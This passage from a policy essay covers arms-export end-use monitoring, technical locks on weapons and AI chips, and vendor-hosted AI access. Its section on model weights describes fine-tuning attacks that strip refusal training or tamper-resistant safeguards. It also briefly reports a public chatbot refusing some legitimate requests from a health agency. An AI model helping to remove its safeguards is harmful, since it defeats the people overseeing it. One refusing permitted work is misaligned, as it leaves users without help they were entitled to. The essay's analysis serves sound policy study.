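Germany has a smaller programme with a similar emphasis. The government long relied on buyers' written promises, but in 2015 it decided to inspect some exports on site, starting with small arms. In these post-shipment checks, German officials visit the buyer and compare the weapons they find with the export papers. They can discover that a rifle has gone to another country, but not whom it was used against.

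### Jeeps outside the embassy

An inventory check can account for every item without showing whether the buyer has misused it. The Pentagon gave jeeps to Guatemala, and the authorities there allegedly misused them several times between 2018 and 2021. In one case, the Pentagon concluded that the purpose was to intimidate US embassy officials, according to GAO's *Northern Triangle* (2022). An inspector checking serial numbers could still have found every jeep.

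Pentagon officials told GAO at the time that Golden Sentry wasn't designed to verify how recipients use equipment. They relied mainly on outside reports for that, but had not considered investigating the allegations GAO found in such reports. GAO recommended that the Pentagon evaluate whether the programme gives reasonable assurance about use, which the law requires where practicable. The Pentagon agreed, but in December 2025 it was still arranging a study with the State Department.

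The Pentagon has also argued that monitoring operational use is "not feasible", according to a letter from Senators Warren, Sanders and Lee published by Vote Smart. It cited the volume of weapons, a shortage of staff, and the danger and difficulty of reaching a battlefield. These are serious objections to sending an official to watch each strike, but they are weaker objections to monitoring software, which can record its own use.

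### 158 incidents and three reports to Congress

By February 2025 the Pentagon's tracker listed 158 possible violations. Monitoring visits had uncovered many of these, and 12 others came from the news or social media. The State Department is responsible for investigating such cases, but GAO's 2025 audit found that it had no standard procedure for this. Of the 53 cases still open, 23 had been with the department for more than three years. The tracker recorded no clear finding for 73 of the 105 closed cases.

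In one of these cases, an adversary obtained an American anti-tank missile. The tracker listed the missile's serial number, but the official responsible told GAO that he had not investigated. Another official did not remember a report that a terrorist organisation had received a US military vehicle. Staff had to search old emails to answer GAO's questions.

Since 2019 the department has reported three violations to Congress. One concerned poor security, and the other two concerned vehicles that had ended up with a hostile armed group. None was a purpose violation, but buyers may still have used their weapons in ways they had not agreed to. Golden Sentry did not check for purpose violations, and the department couldn't show that it had assessed most of the other incidents for reporting.

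Unclear sale terms can also make violations hard to establish. In one case, the Pentagon reported that a buyer might be using an aircraft for unauthorised purposes. The State Department decided that this was not a violation, because the sale terms had not clearly defined the limits on the aircraft's use, and told the embassy to get them clarified. Where an agreement sets no limits on purpose, US law provides a list of permitted purposes that includes "internal security" and "legitimate self-defense". A government that regards protesters as a security threat could count a good deal of surveillance as internal security, much as spyware customers can stretch the word "terrorism", and inspectors could then observe all of it without finding a violation.

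### Israel, and reports of civilian harm

Even counting equipment becomes difficult in a war. The DoD Office of Inspector General's *Audit of DoD's Enhanced End-Use Monitoring in Israel* (2025) found that only 44% of the most sensitive American items available for inspection there in November 2024 had up-to-date reviews, compared with 69% before the war began in October 2023. Reviews of the other 56% were more than 30 days late, according to the Dayton Daily News. The embassy office blamed the fighting and a shortage of staff. Noury (2025) adds that officials could not track 42 deliveries containing more than four million munitions, partly because Israel had already deployed much of the equipment.

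The 44% figure measures late paperwork and missed visits, not missing weapons. According to The Jerusalem Post, the audit also noted that incomplete monitoring doesn't imply misuse. Complete monitoring wouldn't have ruled out misuse either, because an accurate inventory lists a dropped bomb as expended but doesn't record what it hit.

The State Department briefly had a process that started with the people harmed, the Civilian Harm Incident Response Guidance, which it created in 2023 after GAO criticised its oversight of arms used in Yemen. Staff were to establish whether an American weapon was involved, assess whether the buyer had broken its agreement, and decide on a response. GAO's *Human Rights* (2025) found that the department had received 617 reports by December 2024 but had not completed an investigation into any that it considered credible. The department accepted reports only from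 within the US government, although the United Nations and others had identified thousands of incidents in the Israel-Hamas war alone.

In December 2025 the department told GAO that it no longer used the process. No statute required it, and the department did not expect to have enough staff or money to run it. A month later the department said it still tracked civilian harm and used the information when reviewing new sales. That may preserve some of the process's value, but the United States has lost its only formal procedure for tracing a report of civilian deaths to a particular sale.

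### What changed in 2026

President Trump signed Executive Order 14383 on 6 February 2026, mainly to promote American arms sales. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Establishing an America First Arms Transfer Strategy* (2026), gave the Pentagon 90 days to write clear criteria for enhanced monitoring. It also created a group to coordinate monitoring between departments and reduce the risk of diversion.

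The White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Establishes the America First Arms Transfer Strategy* (2026) lists monitoring among the areas where departments should find "efficiencies" to cut delays and bureaucracy. The Stimson Center, a Washington research group, sees the changes as mostly deregulation.

The Defense Security Cooperation Agency (DSCA), which runs Golden Sentry, issued the new criteria on 13 May in memorandum 26-79. *Enhanced End Use Monitoring Criteria SAMM Chapter 8 Update* (2026) requires a general, an admiral or a civilian of similar rank to sign each request to put an item under enhanced monitoring. The requester must consider the damage if an unauthorised holder obtained secret technology, built-in encryption or a weapon small enough for terrorists to hide. The last criterion mentions harm to noncombatants, but only from a weapon that the authorised buyer no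 longer holds.

The criteria for enhanced monitoring don't include how the authorised buyer is likely to use the item. Suppose two targeting systems contain the same secret technology, but one often mistakes farm trucks for military ones. Both would qualify for enhanced monitoring because of that technology, and inspectors would check the locks on both.

Clearer criteria may still help. The Israel audit suggests that inspectors already have more items than they can count, so it makes sense to concentrate on those that would do the most damage in the wrong hands. Another memorandum, 26-72, followed on 20 August. DSCA's *Chapter 8 End Use Monitoring Administrative and Clarification Updates* (2026) tidied the wording of the rules to satisfy earlier audits, and DSCA says it contains no "contextual policy changes".

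Buyers still need American permission to retransfer a system. The order called the approval process "onerous" and gave the State Department 60 days to submit a plan for reducing it, with due regard for technology security, but neither memorandum changed the process. A faster process would not necessarily be worse, but approval is when the US government can ask who the next operators are and what rules they follow. If officials shorten the process by dropping those questions, they lose one of their few chances to ask them before a system is transferred.

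### What a serial number misses

A serial number identifies a physical object, so an inspector can notice when a buyer has given away a missile. A buyer who gives away a copy of software still has the original, and the inspector finds nothing missing.

Suppose an army buys 40 ground stations for its drones, each running a model that draws boxes around military vehicles. Over the next year, a technician copies the model onto a laptop for an allied militia, a contractor fine-tunes it, and a commander lowers the confidence threshold from 90% to 60% because crews complained that it missed vehicles. The army also starts using the system on pickup trucks at roadblocks. An inspector then visits and accurately reports that all 40 stations are in place, with the right serial numbers and locks, and records no problem.

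A better check would use a *cryptographic hash*, a short string calculated from a file. If anyone changes even one of the model's parameters, the hash almost certainly changes too, so an inspector could detect the fine-tuning by comparing the hashes on each station with the approved ones. To learn much about how the system is used, the inspector would still need a usage log, a record the system keeps of what its operators do.

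| What happened | Serial numbers | Hashes of model and settings | Usage log |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technician copied the model to a laptop | Missed | Missed | Missed, unless the copy also reports |
| Contractor fine-tuned the model | Missed | Detected | Detected, if it records the version |
| Commander lowered the threshold | Missed | Detected | Detected, with the date |
| Crews began targeting pickups at roadblocks | Missed | Missed | Partly visible |

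A changed hash proves only that something is different. Vendors update software often, and an army may have good reason to adjust a threshold, so the inspector needs a list of approved versions and an explanation for every exception. Vendors can build systems that cannot run after an unapproved change, but that is enforcement rather than monitoring.

### Location, user and use

The term "end-use monitoring" tends to cover three separate questions about exported AI chips, namely where they are, who controls them and what they are computing. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) separates these questions and discusses how the United States could answer them. Avellar and Grunewald considered methods that could be working within about a year and rated how hard each would be to evade. The ratings are their own judgment and don't come from trials.

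| | Methods, with effectiveness rating | Equivalent for the 40 ground stations |
|---|---|---|
| Location | Site visits, random return requests, signal delays (high); video (medium); shipping documents (low) | Are they at the approved bases? |
| User | Identity checks on customers, audits of those checks (medium) | Does the army still operate them? |
| Use | Audits of computing supplied (medium); comparing stated use with the customer's business (low) | What are crews doing with the boxes? |

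Location is the easiest claim to check because physics and probability help. A server at a known place can send a message to a chip and time the reply. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 km per millisecond, so the chip's distance satisfies:

distance ≤ 200 km × round-trip time in milliseconds / 2

If a chip's reply reaches the timing server after 10 milliseconds, the chip is within about 1,000 km of the server. Each chip holds a secret key that proves which chip is replying. Someone could evade the check, for instance by taking control of the server or using an unusually fast connection. A slow reply is weak evidence that the chip is far away, since the network may be congested.

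An inspector can also ask the owner to send randomly chosen chips to a nearby US embassy within a day or two. If the owner has diverted a share d of its chips, the chance that n requests include at least one missing chip is:

1 − (1 − d)ⁿ

Thirty requests would expose the owner about 96% of the time if 10% of the chips were gone, but only about 26% of the time if 1% were gone, so this method works best against large-scale smuggling. Asking for the actual chip also makes a fake harder to pass off, although the embassy has to check that nobody has moved a serial number onto another chip. US prosecutors allege that three men linked to the server maker Super Micro staged an inspection using non-working replicas with serial-number stickers after the real servers had gone to China.

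An inspector could apply the same arithmetic to use with a complete list of occasions to sample from. A registry can list every chip sold, but nobody outside the army has a list of every time a crew acted on a box. Outsiders instead see the strikes that reporters hear about, which are not a random sample.

Avellar and Grunewald's strongest check on use adds up how much computing a cloud company has supplied to each customer, using its billing and allocation records:

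computation = peak speed per chip × share of capacity used × seconds × number of chips

If 1,000 chips that can each perform 10¹⁵ operations a second run at 40% of capacity for 30 days, they complete about 10²⁴ operations, more than enough to train the model with 8 billion parameters in the earlier example. A monitor can use that total to tell whether a customer has exceeded a limit, but not whether the customer trained a medical assistant or a targeting aid, because training either one could take the same amount of computing.

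### What usage logs could show, and why buyers refuse them

A targeting aid's log could record much more than totals. Each time the software draws a box, the log could store the time, the software version, the threshold, the model's confidence, whether the operator accepted or rejected the box, and how long the operator took to decide. For the Tudun Biri strike, such a log might have shown who approved the second attack and how long the crew had watched after the first.

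Some of the most useful figures don't reveal any targets. Suppose that in the vendor's trial, crews rejected 30% of the boxes and took a median of 45 seconds to decide, but a year after delivery, the army's crews reject 1% and take a median of four seconds. The change could have an innocent cause, such as a move to an empty desert where nearly every vehicle is military. But the vendor would know that its assurance no longer describes what the crews are doing, and it could ask why without learning where any drone had flown.

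A log can't show whether the four-second decisions were right. If the model labeled a farmer's truck a military vehicle and the operator accepted the label, the log records a military vehicle. To find the error, someone has to compare the entry with evidence from the ground. Logs also cover only the copies that keep them, which excludes the one on the militia's laptop.

Buyers have understandable reasons to refuse. A detailed log shows where an army operates, how fast it reacts, and perhaps which informant pointed it to a house. An enemy would pay well for the log, and a war crimes prosecutor might obtain it by court order. The foreign government that reads it may also stop being friendly. The Stimson Center expects long-standing customers to think harder about relying on the United States, which it calls "increasingly capricious and potentially adversarial". Sharing daily records of their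 operations would increase that dependence.

A 2012 edition of DSCA's manual formally required buyers of American arms to permit observation of how they used the items and to supply necessary information about that use. A contract for a targeting aid could make this vague duty specific by requiring, for example, a quarterly report of rejection rates, decision times and changes to thresholds. To check individual decisions, an auditor whom both sides trust could read a random sample on the buyer's premises and take away only the totals. Avellar and Grunewald propose accredited private auditors for chips, partly because the US export control agency has too few staff.

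Sellers may not want logs either, because a vendor that receives evidence of misuse has to act on it and may lose a customer. American guidance on dual-use exports tells companies not to "self-blind" by avoiding information about their customers, but a vendor that never builds a log has no such information to avoid. Officials face a similar but milder temptation. One told GAO that embassy staff might not report badly secured night-vision devices for fear of disrupting relations with the host country.

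### Does monitoring deter, and does it inform the next sale?

Defenders of the present system can reasonably say that keeping weapons with the authorised buyer is valuable in itself, because an army usually has some rules and someone accountable for them, while a smuggler's customer may have neither. Yearly counts also give storekeepers a reason not to sell missiles. Nobody can count the thefts this prevents, but checks can clearly improve when governments fund them. GAO found that American officials in Ukraine at first couldn't observe some sensitive items and let the Ukrainians report on them instead. According to The Intercept (2025), later reviews recorded marked improvement after the United States expanded enhanced monitoring and added staff.

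Monitoring has also affected later decisions at least once. After confirming one transfer violation, the State Department paused security assistance to the country and redirected millions of dollars it had planned to spend there.

GAO examined 12 incidents in 12 countries and found that US officials had approved at least $46 billion in new arms sales to those countries while the incidents were under investigation. Some of the approvals may have been justified, since an allegation isn't proof and a minor violation, such as a missing padlock, is no reason to abandon an ally. But embassy staff are supposed to judge whether a buyer can properly use and protect the next weapon, and they often didn't know how earlier investigations had ended. The State Department agreed to all six of GAO's recommendations for fixing this, but GAO still lists them all as open.

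Better records would help with diversion, but they could make buyers look more trustworthy on use than the evidence allows. Let m be the share of buyers who misuse a system and d the chance that monitoring detects it, and assume that it never accuses anyone falsely. Among buyers with a clean record, the share who misuse the system is:

m(1 − d) / (m(1 − d) + 1 − m)

Suppose 20% of buyers misuse the system. If monitoring detects misuse 80% of the time, about 5% of the buyers with clean records are misusing it. If monitoring detects misuse only 5% of the time, about 19% of them are, so a clean record gives the seller almost no information. Golden Sentry's detection rate for misuse is unknown, but it is probably low, since its inspectors mostly check locks and serial numbers. An official considering a second sale to the army with the 40 ground stations can take a clean inspection as decent evidence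 that the army won't lose them. For evidence about farmers' trucks, the official would do better to read the UN's reports on the war or make the rejection rates a condition of the sale.

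## Which technical locks hold once the buyer has the system?

A technical lock is a limit built into hardware, software or model weights that is supposed to hold without the buyer's cooperation. For example, it is meant to stop a commander from lowering the threshold on a targeting aid. An inspector who compares hashes can discover that change, but perhaps only after crews have used the aid that way for months.

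Locks differ mainly in what keeps them closed. A lock "fails closed" if it stays shut when a legitimate user needs it open.

| What keeps it closed | Who can open it | Does it work offline? | What removal takes | If it fails closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A secret, such as an authorisation code | Anyone with the code | Yes | Stealing the code, guessing it or bypassing the lock | Nobody can use the system until the code arrives |
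| A supply, such as updates or spare parts | The supplier | Yes, but slowly | Another source, or parts from other units | The system wears out or becomes obsolete |
| A physical barrier, such as a sealed case | Usually the maker | Yes | Tools, time and units to spare | Only the maker can repair it |
| A property of the trained model | Nobody, without more training | Yes | Retraining, or adding what is missing | Legitimate users lose the ability too |

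Most serious locks combine several of these. A code needs a barrier to stop a technician from wiring around it, but the barrier is little use if someone can work on it undisturbed for a year.

Withholding supplies takes the longest to work. Three months after Cellebrite stopped licensing its tools in Russia, those already there could still copy a current iPhone. Iran kept some of its American F-14 fighters flying for decades after the United States cut off spare parts in 1979. Software, unlike a fighter, doesn't wear out, although a targeting model will gradually become less useful if the enemy changes its vehicles.

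### Permissive action links

The most ambitious locks in the public record are on American nuclear weapons. In the early 1960s, the United States kept hundreds of them in allied countries under token guard. *Nuclear Command and Control*, a chapter of Ross Anderson's textbook *Security Engineering*, describes a visit to a German airfield where a foreign pilot sat in a plane loaded with working American bombs. The only sign of US control was an 18-year-old sentry with a carbine. The sentry said he would shoot the pilot if the pilot tried to take off without permission, and the visiting official told him to shoot the bomb instead.

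In 1962 President Kennedy ordered technical controls on about 7,000 weapons assigned to NATO commands, whether American or allied troops held them. The result was the permissive action link (PAL), a coded switch inside the weapon. It became part of a system that requires three things before a warhead can detonate:

- *Authorisation*: the president or a lawful successor must have approved the use, which releases the code.
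- *Environment*: sensors must detect the conditions of a real launch. An artillery shell, for example, has to experience thousands of times the force of gravity.
- *Intent*: the officer in command must give an unambiguous signal to use the weapon.

The codes grew from four digits to six and eventually 12. If a lock allows k guesses before it disables the weapon, a thief who guesses at random opens an n-digit lock with probability:

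k / 10ⁿ

A thief who gets five guesses has a one in 2,000 chance of finding a four-digit code and a one in 200 billion chance of finding a 12-digit code. But a thief who can bypass the switch doesn't need to guess, so the designers buried the switch deep in the weapon and added mechanisms that ruin the weapon if somebody tampers with it. They aimed to stop even a person with the weapon, its drawings and the skills of a national laboratory from detonating it without the code.

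Very few exported systems could have a lock like the permissive action link (PAL) on US nuclear weapons. The US government paid for it almost regardless of cost and had rival agencies try to break it. When tests showed that chip fragments a millimetre wide could survive the protective explosion in one control device, engineers rewrote the software to store each key as two components more than a millimetre apart. The weapons are also under armed guard, and nobody below the president may approach one alone, so a PAL mainly has to hold until troops recover the weapon.

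The owner of a nuclear weapon would also much rather destroy it than let a thief use it, but an army would not buy a drone ground station that destroyed itself after a few mistyped codes during a battle. Someone who ruins a copy of a model while trying to unlock it can also make another in minutes, which a thief can't do with a bomb.

Even under these conditions, the people who had to use the locks resisted them. Twenty years after development began, about half the American warheads in Europe still had four-digit code locks. The nuclear researcher Bruce Blair said Strategic Air Command kept the authorisation code for its Minuteman missiles at eight zeros until 1977, although others say this was a different, less important code. Officers may prefer a lock that doesn't work if they worry about being unable to fire.

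### HIMARS launchers and howitzers in Ukraine

Exporters of conventional weapons use much simpler limits. In December 2022, *The Wall Street Journal* reported that the United States had modified the HIMARS rocket launchers it sent to Ukraine so that they couldn't fire ATACMS, a missile with a range of up to 300 km. The rockets Ukraine was using reached about 70 km. According to The War Zone's *Ukrainian HIMARS Can’t Fire Long Range ATACMS Missiles*, the change was also meant to stop Ukraine from firing ATACMS supplied by a third country. Eight foreign armed forces had the missile at the time.

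The reported aim was to back up Ukraine's promise not to attack Russian territory with American weapons, because US officials feared that Ukraine might stop keeping it. President Biden had said in May 2022 that he would not send Ukraine rockets able to strike into Russia, according to Task & Purpose.

The evidence that the lock existed is credible but limited. The *Journal* cited unnamed officials, and the Pentagon refused to discuss how it configures weapons for allies. No outsider established whether the change was to software or hardware. Gustav Gressel, a military analyst, told DW that the United States could reverse the change. Ukraine fired American-supplied ATACMS in October 2023, so the United States had presumably removed the limit from some launchers by then, unless Ukraine used the tracked launchers it had received from European allies.

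The lock also matched the promise poorly. It kept launchers from firing ATACMS even at occupied areas such as Crimea, which American policy allowed Ukraine to strike. Yet the reported change would not have stopped a crew near the border from firing a 70 km rocket into Russia. Ukraine also had other weapons. On the day of the report, Russia said Ukraine had used converted Soviet-era drones to attack two air bases hundreds of miles inside Russia.

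A simpler limit on another weapon failed quickly. The United States sent Ukraine M777 howitzers without GPS navigation and the related onboard computers, partly because Russia might capture and study them. Ukraine installed its own systems and within weeks was using the guns with one of them, its GIS Arta software for coordinating artillery. Leaving a part out works only if the buyer can't get a substitute. The limit on the launchers may have lasted longer because Ukraine could not easily build a 300 km missile.

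### DJI's geofences

In 2013, DJI, the world's largest drone maker, began blocking its civilian drones from entering forbidden zones. According to Fortune (2015), the drone compared its GPS position with a map of these zones, warned the pilot when it was near one and would not fly in. A pilot with a good reason to enter could apply to DJI for an unlocking licence.

In 2015, when DJI introduced a more flexible version of its geofencing, it called strict geofencing "the wrong approach" in most instances. In January 2024 it began replacing no-fly zones with warnings in Britain and several EU countries. It extended the change to most of its consumer and business drones in the United States from 13 January 2025 (DJI, 2025). A pilot who approaches a former no-fly zone there now gets an alert and decides whether to continue.

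DJI gives several reasons. Aviation regulators hold the operator responsible for a flight, and none had required geofencing in the decade since it began. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) can approve many flights near airports instantly, but pilots then had to wait for a person at DJI to review a second application. DJI's zones also didn't always match the FAA's map, so pilots could not be sure where they were allowed to fly.

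The most serious complaint came from rescuers. According to DroneXL (2025), DJI's public safety director described a search for a missing autistic child in bad weather, when the team had no time to submit its permissions. DJI knew of no documented case in which such a delay had led to a death. Its policy chief, Adam Welsh, also said the system "was never going to stop a bad actor", since people could get around it.

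DJI benefits from the change because it no longer needs staff to process unlocking requests day and night, though it says saving money wasn't a main reason. The FAA told Popular Science that it does not require geofencing from manufacturers, which matches DJI's account of the regulators. DJI also reported no evidence of increased risk in Europe, but gave no figures. The old system was imperfect too. Days before the American announcement, a small DJI drone hit a plane fighting the Los Angeles wildfires.

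Welsh's argument about bad actors still overlooks the people a geofence helps most. A tourist who doesn't know there is an airport nearby isn't trying to defeat the lock, and for her a barrier is better than an alert she can dismiss. The change also shows that the vendor controls the lock. People who live near an airport or run a prison may have relied on DJI's geofence, but they had no contract with DJI and no say when it removed the barrier.

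### Why it is easier to lock a place than a target

Geofences and missile blocks need only a simple measurement and a list to check it against. A drone can compare its coordinates with a map, and a launcher can identify the missile loaded on it. The vendor and the buyer will nearly always agree on the result, even if they disagree about the rule.

A lock on unlawful strikes would have to establish much more. It would have to determine that the target is lawful and that the expected harm to civilians is not excessive compared with the expected military advantage. Whether the men beside a pickup are fighters may depend on what they did yesterday. The number of civilians at risk depends on who is inside the house, and the military advantage depends on the commander's plan. None of these facts are visible on camera. Whether a strike is lawful can also change within an hour, because a school may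 lose its legal protection while fighters are firing from it and regain it after they leave.

Vendors therefore use a machine-measurable proxy for the restriction they want to enforce. NSO, for example, made Pegasus block American phone numbers to protect Americans. Such a proxy can both block permitted uses and allow forbidden ones. The HIMARS limit prevented permitted strikes on Crimea but not forbidden strikes just across the border.

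Locks that restrict where a weapon can be used could still prevent some deaths. Coalition aircraft destroyed a bridge on the main food-aid route in Yemen even though it was on the American no-strike list. If the exporter had loaded that list into the aircraft and required a second officer's code to release a bomb near any listed site, at least two people would have had to decide to hit the bridge.

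### Locks on AI chips

The United States wants to keep its most advanced AI chips out of some countries, and it could eventually build that limit into the chips. The timed replies described earlier can show roughly where a chip is. They only monitor the chip, but they would act as a lock if the chip slowed down or stopped whenever it failed a location check.

Checks on a chip's location are close to ready. Engineers have built a rough version for Nvidia's H100 chip, and Avellar and Grunewald report that Nvidia is developing its own, reportedly starting with its newer Blackwell chips. They estimate the cost at under $1 million for the chip's built-in software and $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year for a network of servers. Nvidia presents its software as opt-in, so a smuggler could presumably leave it off. The checks also can't begin until someone installs the chip and connects it to a network,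 so they wouldn't detect a theft from a warehouse.

The Chip Security Act, a bill in Congress, would require location checks on exported advanced chips. It passed the House Foreign Affairs Committee unanimously in March 2026.

Limits on what a chip can do are much further off. One idea is to license the owner for a certain number of operations, which a meter inside the chip counts down. The chip could work offline until the meter reaches zero, then would stop until it received a new licence with a valid digital signature.

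Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, rated 20 such mechanisms for readiness. On-chip metering fell into the "requires R&D" category, meaning that it is technically plausible but has no working prototype. He compares three designs:

- *Thousands of small meters* would be spread across the chip. Each needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 of them would use at most 400 million, or 0.5% of the 80 billion on an H100. An attacker would have to disable many of them, but each is physically exposed.
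- *A single guard processor* would sit in a sealed enclosure and watch everything that enters or leaves the chip. It is easier to protect, but everything depends on it, and nobody has published how much it would slow the chip down.
- *Existing counters*, which chips already have for finding faults, would be the cheapest to adapt. They are also the easiest to tamper with, because their designers never meant them to resist the owner.

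Ansari cites an estimate that metered chips would take 18 months to four years to develop, and another four years before enough of them are in use. If a chip maker had started when he published in April 2026, the chips would become widespread between late 2031 and spring 2034. He also warns that such locks are practical only while a few companies make nearly all the advanced chips, and that this may not remain true for much longer than it would take to develop and spread the metered chips.

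He thinks the chips only need to be *tamper-evident*, not impossible to break, meaning that anyone who opens one leaves signs an inspector can find. This is a sensible target for a data centre that expects inspections, but it wouldn't help with a chip that has already disappeared, since nobody will inspect it.

### Locks inside a model's weights

An open-weight model has no physical case to seal, and its users don't need anything more from the developer, so any lasting limit has to be part of the weights. Developers have tried to build in such limits by keeping dangerous knowledge out of the model and by training it to resist later changes.

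*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested the first approach. The researchers built a multi-stage filter to remove text related to biological threats from training data. They then trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, some on filtered data and some on unfiltered data. Filtering greatly reduced the models' knowledge of biological threats, and the researchers saw no loss of unrelated abilities.

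The researchers then tried to teach the filtered models the missing knowledge by fine-tuning them on up to 300 million tokens of text about biological threats, in as many as 10,000 training steps. The models still substantially resisted this. Earlier safeguards, which developers added after the main training, had struggled to withstand more than a few dozen steps.

The difference is probably that refusal training leaves the knowledge in the weights, whereas a filtered model has to learn the subject first. But the test doesn't show that the lock would hold against an attacker with a large budget. The attack used less than a thousandth as much text as the original training, which took about 550 billion tokens, and a government could pay for far more.

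The filtered models could still use dangerous information if someone supplied it, for example through a search tool. The howitzers had the same weakness, since Ukraine added the missing computers. Filtering works best for knowledge that is hard to find elsewhere, and doesn't prevent harms that need no special knowledge. It also withholds the same knowledge from every user, whether a vaccine laboratory or a terrorist.

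In the other approach, the developer trains the model to keep its safeguards after somebody fine-tunes it, typically by simulating tampering during training. These protections have often failed when independent researchers tested them, which is consistent with Casper and colleagues' doubts about lasting safeguards.

### A careless buyer, a thief and a determined state

How well a lock works can depend heavily on who holds the system. The judgments in this table are rough and assume a thief with little time and no expert help.

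| | Careless buyer | Thief | Determined state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code in self-disabling hardware | Holds | Usually holds | May hold for years |
| Withheld updates and parts | Works slowly | Works slowly | Causes delay and expense |
| Geofence or blocked function in software | Usually holds | May hold | Probably fails |
| Filtered training data | Usually holds | Holds if the missing material is hard to find | Causes some delay |
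| Weights trained to resist change | May hold | Weak | Weak |

A careless buyer isn't trying to remove safeguards, so even a simple lock can prevent a good deal of harm. If the railway's vendor had required a code to switch off the approval step, a new administrator could not have disabled it by clicking through a menu. The exception is a model's refusals, which a careless buyer can weaken without noticing by fine-tuning the model on harmless data.

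A state has more engineers than a thief, but it also has more units to unlock. If the first successful removal costs F and each further unit costs u, the average cost for N units is about:

F/N + u

Suppose removing the lock for the first time costs $10 million. That is probably more than a single stolen drone is worth to a thief. A state with 1,000 drones pays an average of only $10,000 per drone if its engineers can copy the same software fix to all of them, because each additional drone then costs almost nothing to unlock. If every drone has its own secret in its own sealed chip, and opening each chip costs another $50,000, the average rises to about $60,000. Separate secrets therefore matter most against a large buyer. With a published model, someone who removes a lock can share the unlocked version, which others can then use at almost no cost.

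According to *Nuclear Command and Control*, nuclear weapon designers assume the worst case, in which a renegade government sacrifices several stolen bombs and some of its technicians to get one bomb that works. An exporter that can't plan for a buyer willing to take such losses should treat a lock as a way to delay a hostile state, and should not sell that state anything that would still be dangerous after the delay.

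### Why buyers object

A lock is one more part that can break. Suppose a data centre has 10,000 metered chips that each renew a licence once a day, and a renewal wrongly fails one time in 100,000. The chance that at least one chip stops on a given day is:

1 − (1 − 0.00001)¹⁰'⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 9.5%

If a training run needs every chip, it will stop about every 10 or 11 days unless the engineers have spares ready. Such a failure costs a company money, but an air defence crew might have only seconds to replace a unit that wrongly stopped.

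Locks can also shut buyers out when nothing has broken. Britain worried that under the American system, a nuclear submarine's commander might be unable to fire if an attack had killed the president and every lawful successor. Britain therefore keeps the arming material in safes on board its submarines, along with a letter from the prime minister, and the officers can fire if they agree. It accepted a greater risk of unauthorised use so that an enemy couldn't disable its deterrent by destroying the government.

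A vendor may describe a lock as protection for civilians, but the seller can also use it to enforce its own foreign policy. The HIMARS limit was meant to prevent escalation, and it would have stopped lawful strikes on military bases as well as unlawful strikes. Gressel criticised American restraint for signalling to President Putin that he might win by waiting. Other buyers may be less troubled. Serhiy Hrabsky, a former Ukrainian officer, told DW that the limits on allied weapons didn't concern him, because Ukraine used its own systems.

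A buyer could reduce its dependence on one government by having several parties share the key. Cryptographers call this *secret sharing*, and concern about losing central command of nuclear weapons helped inspire its development. Suppose the unlocking code is 7. A computer picks a random slope, say 3, and draws a line that starts at a height of 7. It gives three parties the line's height one, two and three steps along, which is 10, 13 and 16. Any two of them can work out the slope and trace the line back to 7, but one party alone can't tell where the line starts. (Real systems use much larger numbers and a different kind of arithmetic, so that a single share reveals nothing.)

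An exporter, an allied government and an international body could each hold a share of the code for a weapon's long-range mode. The buyer could then unlock that mode with any two shares, even if the exporter had changed its mind or lost contact. But the exporter would lose its veto, which a government as worried about escalation as the United States was in 2022 would probably refuse to give up.

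## Can a vendor keep its limits in force by hosting the system itself?

An exporter keeps its veto if it never delivers the system. With *hosted access*, the system stays on computers run by the vendor or its partner, and the buyer sends in data and gets back results. If the railway's vendor had hosted its video software, the police force abroad could have used it but would have had no units to give to a border guard.

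A vendor that hosts its own system has controls that are hard to get from a licence on a downloaded model or a lock on a delivered drone. It can keep its filters running, because customers can't reach the computers they run on. It can also see at least some of what customers do, correct a fault for everyone at once, and cut a customer off. When Anthropic switched off Mythos 5 and Fable 5 in June 2026, both stopped working for every user, which a publisher of open weights could not have achieved.

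Updating a hosted model can also invalidate an earlier safety assurance. If a hospital tests the model in March and the vendor replaces it in April, the hospital's evidence is out of date, although the hospital has changed nothing. The vendor can freeze a version for one customer, but that customer then misses later fixes.

### Public Claude and Claude Gov

How much control a vendor keeps depends on who runs the computers. Anthropic offers its Claude models to the public and has supplied special versions, called Claude Gov, to the Pentagon since March 2025. The Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), issued in a lawsuit between the two, describes this difference in control unusually clearly.

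| | Public Claude | Claude Gov on Pentagon systems |
|---|---|---|
| Safety training | Yes | Yes, in models made for national security users |
| Monitoring | Detects harmful use in real time and can sometimes intervene | Records risk scores that Anthropic can't see, and can't intervene |
| Usage policy | Anthropic's full list of restrictions | Allows offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection, but bans lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans |
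| Can Anthropic shut it off? | Yes | No |

Anthropic has no technical control over the model after handing it to the Pentagon or one of the Pentagon's main contractors. It can't read the Pentagon's prompts or alter a model after installation, so the two bans are "a purely contractual limit", in the court's words. Users reach Claude Gov through a partner's hosted platform, but for Anthropic the arrangement is much more like delivering software than hosting it.

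Each of these arrangements has a sensible reason. A military can't let a company read its secret prompts, and some customers need looser limits. A disease agency, for example, may well need answers that a chatbot should refuse to give the general public. In 2025 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) used the public version of Claude, which refused some of the agency's requests. Anthropic then worked with its partners to adapt access to the CDC's mission and expertise.

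But a special version has a different configuration (K in the earlier formula), so safety results for the public model don't automatically cover it. The Pentagon and its cloud providers test each new Claude Gov model before use, and Anthropic neither performs nor supervises those tests. A buyer ought to do roughly this kind of testing, but the vendor may then never learn how the model behaves in its most dangerous use.

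### Microsoft and Unit 8200

Microsoft had more control over the computers in its own dispute with a military customer. On 6 August 2025 the *Guardian*, working with +972 Magazine and Local Call, reported that Unit 8200, an Israeli military intelligence unit, was using Microsoft's Azure cloud to store and process intercepted phone calls of Palestinians in Gaza and the West Bank (Human Rights Watch, *Microsoft Should Avoid Contributing to Rights Abuses*, 2025). According to Amnesty International, the system held millions of civilian calls, which the unit could replay and analyse.

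Microsoft reviewed the report and acted on 25 September, 50 days after it appeared. Davies and Abraham (2025) report in *Microsoft terminates Israeli military's access to technology* that the company told Israeli officials the unit had broken its terms of service by storing the surveillance data in Azure.

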